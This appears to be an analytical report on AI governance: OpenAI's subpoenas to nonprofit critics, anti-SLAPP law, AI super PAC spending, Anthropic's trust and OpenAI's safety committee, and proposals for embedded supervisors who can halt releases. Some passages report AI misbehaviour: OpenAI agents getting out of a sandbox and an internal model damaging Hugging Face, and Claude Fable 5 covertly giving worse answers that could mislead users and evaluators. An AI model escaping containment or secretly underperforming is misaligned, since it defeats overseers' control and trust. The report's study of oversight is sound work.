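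The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted the nine requests that OpenAI sent to Encode. The table shortens them and combines two similar ones.

| What OpenAI requested | Limited to Musk, suspected allies or a takeover? |
|---|---|
| Musk's part in founding Encode | Yes |
| Coordination and messages with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI (two requests) | Yes |
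| Donations from Musk | Yes |
| Every funder, with amounts and dates | No |
| Everything about OpenAI's governance or structure | No |
| Everything about SB 53 or its effect on OpenAI | No |
| Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI | Yes |
| Any bid to buy OpenAI | Yes |

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home during dinner. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics, and said Musk had never funded or spoken to Encode. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder and only employee, said he would happily have answered a question about Musk. Instead, he said, OpenAI in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring.

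Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. Kwon called subpoenas a routine step and said lawyers normally start with broad wording and negotiate it down. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups' backers might own stakes in the company's rivals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

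Some of the company's suspicions were flimsy. It saw a possible link to Musk because the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned Tesla Place said they had named it after the street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

#### Applying the test

Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with several of the groups, accepts that OpenAI had a real dispute with Musk and that outsiders might have held relevant evidence. But he points out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that the Midas Project, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had not filed briefs in the case.

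The breadth of the requests is much harder to justify. OpenAI demanded all of Encode's documents about SB 53, "including" any that involved Musk, so the request was not limited to him. It also reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology about two other California bills. A company does not need a nonprofit's messages to lawmakers to find out whether Musk funded the group. Kwon is right that lawyers often narrow such requests, but a small group has to find a lawyer first.

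The timing supports both sides. Johnston's subpoenas arrived on 19 August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53 and two state attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring. The judge also let OpenAI's claims against Musk proceed that month, so the company had a good reason to collect evidence.

The court was sceptical of OpenAI's wider search for evidence. A judge who had let the company investigate Musk's attempt to buy it reconsidered that month after "having seen the scope" of its requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August a magistrate judge postponed further inquiries into the $97.4 billion offer and Meta's role. But no judge appears to have ruled on whether the demands to the nonprofits were proper. Encode objected in writing, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. In October Kwon wrote that the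 period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of the company's questions remained unanswered.

The requests about Musk were therefore reasonable self-defence, but the three unlimited ones were not. OpenAI's leaders may not have meant to frighten anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee thought they might have hired aggressive lawyers and supervised them badly. Kwon's public defence makes that explanation less persuasive, because he could have withdrawn the broad requests and apologised instead. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

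In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the court dismissed his claims (PBS News, *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, 2026). Other claims and counterclaims in the case were still unresolved, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

There are few documented cases from 2026 of a developer taking legal action against a small critic. In April OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026), but Musk runs a rival developer and can easily afford lawyers. The true number could be higher, because targets do not always go public. Calvin, for example, waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling his full story, to avoid distracting from the bill.

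### Why anti-SLAPP laws may not reach a subpoena

Most American states have anti-SLAPP laws. Under California's, a defendant can ask the court to strike a claim that arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The plaintiff then has to show a reasonable chance of winning, or the judge throws the claim out and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees. The court usually pauses evidence gathering while it decides, which saves the defendant a great deal of money.

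In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by Musk's company X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the platform. The judge wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

OpenAI had not sued Encode or the Midas Project, so the two groups had no claim to ask a court to strike. Some anti-SLAPP laws do cover a few kinds of subpoena. Washington, D.C., for example, has a special procedure for blocking demands that would identify a speaker, but it would not stop a demand for a named group's emails about a bill. The EU's anti-SLAPP directive, which member states had to put into national law by May 2026, also addresses abusive lawsuits rather than demands for information from people outside a case.

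Recipients of a federal subpoena can also object in writing, and the company must then ask a judge to enforce its demand. The judge can reject or narrow a demand that is irrelevant or too burdensome, and can make the company pay for the burden. American courts also protect the privacy of political association. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to reveal its members. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied the same principle to a private lawsuit and protected a campaign's internal messages. Once a group shows that disclosure would probably discourage people from taking part, the other side must show that the material is highly relevant and not available elsewhere.

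These rules would probably have defeated OpenAI's broadest requests. But to use them, a group has to know them and meet a short deadline, and it may not recover its costs.

### What a subpoena costs a small group

The Midas Project brought in less than $75,000 in the year before it was subpoenaed. At $805 an hour, the rate TURN received for a senior lawyer in its utility case, that would pay for at most 93 hours of work, or a little over two working weeks. Encode, which had three full-time staff, found a lawyer who worked for free. Calvin told Field that this saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

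Johnston later tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. This may be the most lasting harm, since a group without insurance takes a bigger risk each time it publishes. Large companies also object to such subpoenas. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta called its subpoena in the Musk case "overly burdensome", but Meta had the money to contest it.

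The demands also threatened the groups' relationships with their sources and partners. The Midas Project had relied on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees for The OpenAI Files, a report on the company. A former employee who fears that OpenAI will read their messages may decide not to talk to researchers in the future, even if the group never hands any messages over.

Evidence of a wider chilling effect is thin. Most of it is testimony from recipients, who have an interest in showing that OpenAI treated them badly. The insurers' refusals are more concrete, although they too come from Johnston's account. The most visible recipients stayed active. Encode kept supporting SB 53, the Future of Life Institute kept grading OpenAI, and the Midas Project made its allegation about the missing risk tiers a year later. But these are the groups that found lawyers and attracted publicity.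 A source who stopped answering calls, or a person who decided not to start a watchdog group, would not appear in the news. A survey of nonprofits and their sources could look for such cases, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Political spending against safety laws

Pressure on lawmakers also matters because they decide what rights outside groups have. Much of the AI industry's political money goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

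The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. In November 2025 it promised to keep Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written an AI safety bill called the RAISE Act, out of Congress. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that the network said this was payback for his work on the bill. No politician is entitled to office, and the spending is legal, but political spenders rarely state such a motive so explicitly.

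The network's main fund, Leading the Future, received $50.3 million between August and December 2025 and spent $11 million, according to its official filing (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had $31.5 million left after sending $20 million to two affiliated funds, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Bores lost his primary in June, although his side was better funded. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks’ combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent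 in the primaries.

The industry did no better in November. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Two funds linked to it spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

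These results weaken the threat, but they cannot show how many lawmakers decided not to propose a safety bill. A politician without $15 million of outside support might also find an $8 million campaign much more frightening than Bores did. And much of the support for safety laws comes from another developer, Anthropic. Its chief executive gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections. A lawmaker who depends on Public First may therefore be less willing to confront Anthropic.

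### Protecting critics without making them immune

The most useful reform would require a judge's permission before a company can subpoena an outside advocacy group for its donor list or its messages to lawmakers. The company would have to explain why it needs the material and why its opponent in the lawsuit cannot provide it. In the Musk case, OpenAI had some reason to look elsewhere, because its opponents had said their discussions of the takeover bid were mostly oral. That might have justified asking a group about Musk's involvement, but not demanding everything it had on SB 53.

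A large company could also pay the reasonable costs of any small group it subpoenas. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to do so. An AI oversight fund could set aside money for the legal defence of groups that cannot buy insurance.

Critics must still be accountable for what they say, because a false accusation can damage a company. An anti-SLAPP law rightly lets a claim go ahead if the company has good evidence. OpenAI's concern about hidden funding was also reasonable in principle, because a developer could secretly fund a nonprofit to attack a rival. But the public has as much interest as OpenAI in knowing who funds critics, and a subpoena gives that information only to the company that sent it.

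Lawmakers could instead require any group that wants a tripartite seat or public money to publish the names of its major donors. A requirement for all charities might not survive in court, because the Supreme Court in 2021 struck down California's rule that charities report their major donors to the state. Political funds should face equally strict disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising The Intercept's analysis, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules.

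## Trustees and oversight bodies inside AI companies

Outside critics like the Midas Project work mainly from published documents and have to find their own lawyers. A trustee or committee member inside a developer can question the chief executive and may see internal documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both have oversight bodies whose job is to protect the public's interest as well as the company's. But each company helped design its own overseer, so it is debatable whether these bodies count as third parties.

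### Five tests of independence

An oversight body can be tested on five points: who appoints and removes its members, what it may see, what it can block, who pays it, and whom it may speak to. Appointment and removal come first because an overseer whom managers can dismiss will hesitate to object.

An overseer that relies on managers' summaries will miss whatever the managers leave out. If it cannot block anything, the company can hear its objections and proceed anyway. If its income rises with the company's value, it has a reason to approve a release. If it must keep its objections secret, it cannot warn a regulator that the company has overruled it. A body could pass all five tests and still fall short of tripartism, because it would have no standing to enforce the law.

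### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. In 2023 it added a trust with seats for five trustees, whom it tries to insulate from any financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a special class of stock that pays no dividends but lets it elect and remove directors. The trust can now choose four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

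The founders helped choose the first trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

In October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). None of the four has made a career in AI safety. Paul Christiano, an early trustee who had, stepped down in April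 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute.

Anthropic has to tell the trust in advance about some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). According to Anthropic, trustees also advise the company's leaders on critical decisions about AI's risks, so they presumably learn a good deal. It is unclear whether they can demand test results or have their own technical staff to interpret them.

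Accounts differ on what the trust can block. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the trust can block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the company's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts could be right, because the trust works through the directors it elects. If trustees disliked a planned release, they could urge those directors to oppose it and replace any who refused, but the release might happen before they finished.

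Empty seats weaken this power further. One of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others even if they had all agreed. The chief executive normally breaks ties. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier critique, had already faulted the trust for not replacing two departed trustees or filling an empty board seat.

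Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, but the company publishes that report, and it is unclear whether trustees could publish an objection themselves or take it to a regulator. Less than a month before Anthropic's shares began trading, Bilanz reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. A public listing normally gives investors more say over a company, and ABC News expects the pressure for profits to test Anthropic's public commitments (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). The share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) limits this pressure by giving the seven co-founders a jointly held share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares the company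 sells. This share carries no vote on the trust's directors, but it normally lets the founders decide who fills the other board seats.

The listing therefore protects the trust from outside investors, but not from insiders. Under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). This was the main complaint in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of stock, which votes on a few specified matters.

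Overruling the trust would not be easy, since several groups have to agree to any change in the structure. But the people best placed to do it are the ones the trust oversees, namely the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, and the employees who work for them.

The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. More encouragingly, both members of the board's safety and risk committee, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, are directors appointed by the trust.

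The trust will probably gain power once enough founders have left, because their special share will then disappear. Mowshowitz doubts this will do much for safety, since he sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

### The OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have now. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and the nonprofit's directors could dismiss the chief executive without shareholder approval. On 17 November they fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after the firing, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

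The directors had legal authority, but by one member's account they were poorly informed. Helen Toner later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors also lacked the support of employees and investors, many of whom stood to lose money. A planned sale of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was in doubt until Altman returned.

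An independent review later found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model. But it is good evidence that a board will struggle to dismiss a chief executive whom staff and investors support. That matters for Anthropic's trust because it depends largely on its power over who sits on the board. Anthropic's employees might defend the trust more readily than OpenAI's defended their board, but the trustees would be unwise to count on it.

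### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when the company made it independent and gave it authority to delay releases. In October 2025, after months of pressure from outside groups, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring after the company accepted conditions.

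Stokel-Walker reports that under the California agreement, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The Foundation's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. Managers still decide first. An internal group assesses the risks and makes a recommendation, then Altman or someone he designates chooses whether to release the model.

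The committee's power to halt a release is more practical than the power Anthropic's trust has, because the committee can reject one model without removing anyone. However, halting a release does not affect models that the company uses only internally, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The committee could have demanded safer testing only if it had known about the warning signs, and OpenAI's own staff did not understand their significance until July.

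OpenAI's overseers are less independent. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are more independent because they sit only on the Foundation's board. They are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the committee, and Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, who joined in September 2026. Both can observe the company board's meetings but cannot vote.

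The Foundation also has a financial conflict of interest, because it owns 26% of the company. If the company were worth $500 billion, the stake would be worth $130 billion, and a delayed release that cut the company's value by 5% would cost the Foundation $6.5 billion. The directors would not lose this money personally, but they would have less to give to charity, so even a conscientious director might hesitate to delay a release.

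OpenAI's arrangement is clearly stronger than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI made its promises to two public officials, who have a reason to act if it breaks them, whereas Anthropic's trust depends on corporate documents that insiders can change if enough of them agree.

### Meta's Oversight Board and the developers with nothing similar

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. One of its founding members describes it in *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026). Meta chose many of the first members, but the Board now recruits its own. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company. For example, the Board overturned Meta's removal of a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams. Its wider recommendations are not binding, but the Board publishes an assessment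 of how Meta responds to them.

| | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's committee | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses members | Trustees, consulting Anthropic | The Foundation's board | The Board itself |
| What it sees | Advance notice of some major actions | Chair can attend company board meetings | Material on each case |
| What it can block | Nothing directly | A model's release | Decisions on individual posts |
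| Financial ties | Trustees have no stake | Foundation owns 26% of the company | Only Meta funds it |
| What it makes public | A commentary in the company's report | No decisions | Rulings and Meta's responses |

Meta's Oversight Board is the most open of the three, but it has an easier job than a body that decides whether to delay an AI model. A delay could cost billions of dollars, and the evidence for it might be too dangerous to publish, whereas restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, and anyone can watch the video and judge the ruling. The Board also has no role in deciding whether Meta's own AI models are safe to release.

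No other leading developer is publicly known to have a separate overseer with the power to choose directors or halt a model. Google, SpaceX's AI division, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have directors and, in some cases, internal safety councils. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. This would cover companies that would never create one voluntarily, but a rule limited to start-ups would miss Google and Meta. A committee of ordinary directors would also be less independent than OpenAI's.

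### Whether any of these bodies has stopped a release

There is no public record of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee delaying or changing a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in late 2025 whether the committee had ever done so, he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential. Altman did postpone a model that anyone would be able to download in July 2025, saying it needed more safety tests, but he presented this as the company's own decision.

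An effective committee might persuade managers to fix a problem before they announced a release date. Outsiders would then see only a normal release, just as they would if the committee had objected and been overruled, or had never looked. The lack of a public veto is therefore weak evidence about whether a committee is effective. Just Security criticises OpenAI's committee for not stopping the company from adding mental health features to ChatGPT, but the committee may have examined and approved them.

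Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally is just as hard to interpret. Its previous policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. The public has no way to find out whether the trustees agreed that pausing alone would achieve little, or objected and were unable to prevent the change.

### A supervisor with the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes putting an independent supervisor inside each frontier laboratory. It defines control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping can still make a difference. The supervisors would have an employee's access, like the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised, but they would also have independent funding and the power to stop decisions, which those evaluators would lack.

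A supervisor with a concern would take it to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body outside the company, with a time limit for each step. As a last resort, the supervisor could stop three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox

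All the participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, and none could dismiss its own supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues think developers could begin this arrangement by contract and that governments should eventually make it law. Banks in New York had a similar system before the United States had a central bank, in which their clearing house examined members and could expel those that failed.

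As a first step, they ask developers only to publish who holds each power, how many decisions were challenged, how many changed as a result, and how long each model took to build and to be checked by an independent team. Developers could do this without slowing down or revealing technical secrets, and it would make the silence of trustees and committees much easier to interpret.

The list of stops should also include halting any test after a suspected failure of containment. Nobody at OpenAI decided to let its agents out of their sandbox, so a supervisor who could only forbid such a decision could not have prevented the attack. Preventing it would have required someone to understand the signs in May and suspend tests inside the sandbox.

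The evidence for the proposal is mostly analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it with fifty older mechanisms, including referees, quarantine and bank supervision, and accept that their theories do not establish that it would work. They also discuss a failure in which the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

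### Coming to share the company's outlook

Supervisors who work inside a company every day may come to see its problems as its managers do. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised large banks. His report described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks where they worked, and quoted an employee who saw capture begin within three weeks. These supervisors had public salaries and legal powers, so independent funding alone would not prevent capture.

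Trustees and committee members meet managers less often, but they also have reasons to stay friendly. Other trustees can see from Cuéllar's move to a job at Anthropic that the company may one day offer them a senior position, though there is no evidence that he was lenient toward it beforehand. A waiting period of about two years before taking such a job would make the prospect less tempting.

The capture game suggests how sympathetic to the firm a supervisor can be before capture becomes profitable. In the worked example, a firm had to raise the weight that each guardian gave its interests from 0 to 0.6 before the guardian would tolerate cheating. Suppose the second guardian is a resident supervisor who can punish the firm but already gives the firm's interests a weight of *s*. The firm spends 1.2 to win over the regulator and 2(0.6 − *s*) to win over the supervisor. Harmful capture is worth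 2 to the firm, so its net gain is 2*s* − 0.4, which is positive when *s* exceeds 0.2.

Efficient capture nets the firm 0.6 if *s* is between 0.2 and 0.6, because the supervisor is sympathetic enough not to be needlessly harsh. The firm therefore prefers harmful capture only if *s* is above 0.5, meaning the supervisor cares more about the company's interests than the public's. But nobody can measure *s* in a real supervisor, and it may rise with each year the supervisor works inside the company.

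Rotating supervisors would slow this, but sending their reports to someone outside the company would be a better safeguard. If a regulator and an approved public interest group both received a supervisor's concerns and the company's replies, they could notice when the concerns became rarer or milder. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee could begin by hiring their own technical staff and publishing their objections, after a delay if necessary.

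## When outside pressure changed what developers did

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's committee keep their objections private, so the public cannot tell whether they have changed anything. Outside campaigns leave a better record, because critics publish their demands and anyone can see what the company did next. But a developer that does what a critic asked may have been planning to do it anyway.

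### A test of influence

An outsider has influenced a developer if the developer would have acted differently without the outsider. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so the evidence has to be indirect. It should include a specific demand, a later change that matches it, and something that connects the two, such as an admission by the company or timing that is hard to explain in any other way. An assessment should also consider what else may have contributed to the change, such as a new law, a rival's lawsuit or the company's own earlier plans.

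Some changes matter more than others. Publishing a safety report or rewording a promise changes a document. Letting evaluators into the office changes a practice, because staff then work differently. Cancelling a release or a corporate restructuring changes a decision. One kind of change does not guarantee another. METR's criticism led Anthropic to publish better evidence, but there is no public sign that the criticism delayed a model.

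### OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its commercial subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit that controlled the subsidiary would get shares in the new company but lose control of it. Investors wanted the change, and the $40 billion funding round that SoftBank led the following spring could be cut to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could each have gone to court to stop the plan.

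Two campaigns lobbied the attorneys general, with different aims. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, wanted them to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent nonprofit, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its precedent was Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer whose conversion in the 1990s paid for two independent foundations. The San Francisco Foundation, a leading member, did not object to OpenAI's conversion as long as the charitable assets were safe. In April 2025 the second campaign, a group that included Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees, published Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control.

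On 5 May OpenAI dropped the plan and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Altman told employees that the company had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the offices of both attorneys general, Fortune (2025) reported.

Companies rarely name a cause so openly, but OpenAI had a reason to credit civic leaders rather than an opponent in court. Fortune (2025) pointed out that competitors had also objected and that Elon Musk had sued to stop the plan. Delaware's attorney general had been reviewing the plan since at least December 2024, months before the open letter. The officials were probably decisive, since OpenAI could not safely go ahead without their approval. The campaigns gave them legal arguments and would have made a quiet approval embarrassing, but it is impossible to tell how much difference that made.

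The revised plan still turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, and Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again. Under the old structure, the subsidiary's managers had a contractual duty to put OpenAI's mission first, and the attorneys general could enforce this through their authority over the nonprofit. A public benefit corporation would not have that duty by default.

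The October terms restored part of it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The attorneys general also secured the Foundation's powers over directors and releases. They then said they would not oppose the restructuring, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The critics did not get an independent nonprofit with its own assets. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* explains that the deal also removed the limits on investors' profits. For the earliest backers, returns had been capped at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft, which also could have blocked the deal, ended up with a stake worth $135 billion. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the new arrangement.

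Outside pressure changed a major decision about who formally controls OpenAI, but investors still got most of what they wanted. No public evidence shows that the new terms have changed a model release.

### Late and missing safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A year earlier, at a summit in Seoul, it had joined other developers in promising to be open about how they assess their models. Google told reporters that the release was experimental and it would publish the card once the model was generally available. Journalists and researchers complained, and on 16 April Google published a short card. Critics called it thin, and Google released a fuller version at the end of the month.

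The model did not become generally available until June, so Google published about two months earlier than it had said it would. This suggests that the complaints sped up publication. They may also have affected the level of detail, but Google had always meant to publish something.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and it never accepted that it had broken a promise. In November it launched Gemini 3 Pro and, the same month, published both a model card and a report under its safety framework. This looks like better practice, but European rules on documenting new models had applied since August, so the critics can claim only some of the credit.

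xAI's case is weaker. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revision within three months. In May the Midas Project pointed out that the deadline had passed, and that the draft covered only future models that xAI was not yet developing. The final framework appeared on 20 August, along with a model card for Grok 4, which xAI had launched without one six weeks earlier.

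That matches what the critics had asked for, but xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework. The Code seems a better explanation than the criticism, because a company worried about its reputation would probably not have waited another three months. Even with a framework, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

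### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed in the technical documentation for a new model, Claude Fable 5, that the model would give worse answers to some requests without telling the user. This applied to requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the large language models behind systems like Claude. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* infers that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models.

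*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the limits infuriated researchers, some of whom called them "secret sabotage". They feared that the limits would spoil academic tests of the model and hold back research in the public interest. The secrecy bothered them more, because users could no longer tell whether the model was performing at its full ability. It could also have misled independent evaluators, who might have got a falsely reassuring score when testing how well Fable 5 could help build a better AI.

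Anthropic gave way on the secrecy on 10 June. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it would visibly hand flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give software developers a reason. Anthropic told WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

This is the clearest case of influence here. The objection was specific, the change came quickly and matched it, and the company admitted a mistake. No law or lawsuit explains the change instead. But Anthropic kept the limits themselves, conceding the point that was easiest for it to give up. Willison, a software developer, would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits altogether. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, argued for nearly the opposite of Anthropic's policy, in which the company with the best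 model should not use it to build frontier AI but everyone else should be free to.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The previous version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, listed capability levels and the safeguards each required. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had also committed to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. The third version, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

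The company's main argument was competition. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some force, because a pause by one cautious developer might hand the lead to a less cautious one, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked over more than two years and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent.

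According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected instead that Anthropic's policies had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of addressing the harm today's chatbots can do. Critics will struggle to settle on a shared demand if they have different views of what a safety framework is for.

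They had little to threaten Anthropic with in any case. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, and it lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The only penalty for dropping the commitment was a worse reputation among people who follow AI safety, and Anthropic accepted it. Fear of that penalty may have kept Anthropic from dropping the commitment before 2026, but there is no way to check.

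### The campaign before Anthropic's stock market listing

On 9 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (City AM, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*).

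The same month, Altman and Musk backed Dario Amodei's proposal to place outside auditors inside the leading developers. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given METR the employee-level access Amodei had pledged. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026), calls this a first step towards keeping Anthropic's promise.

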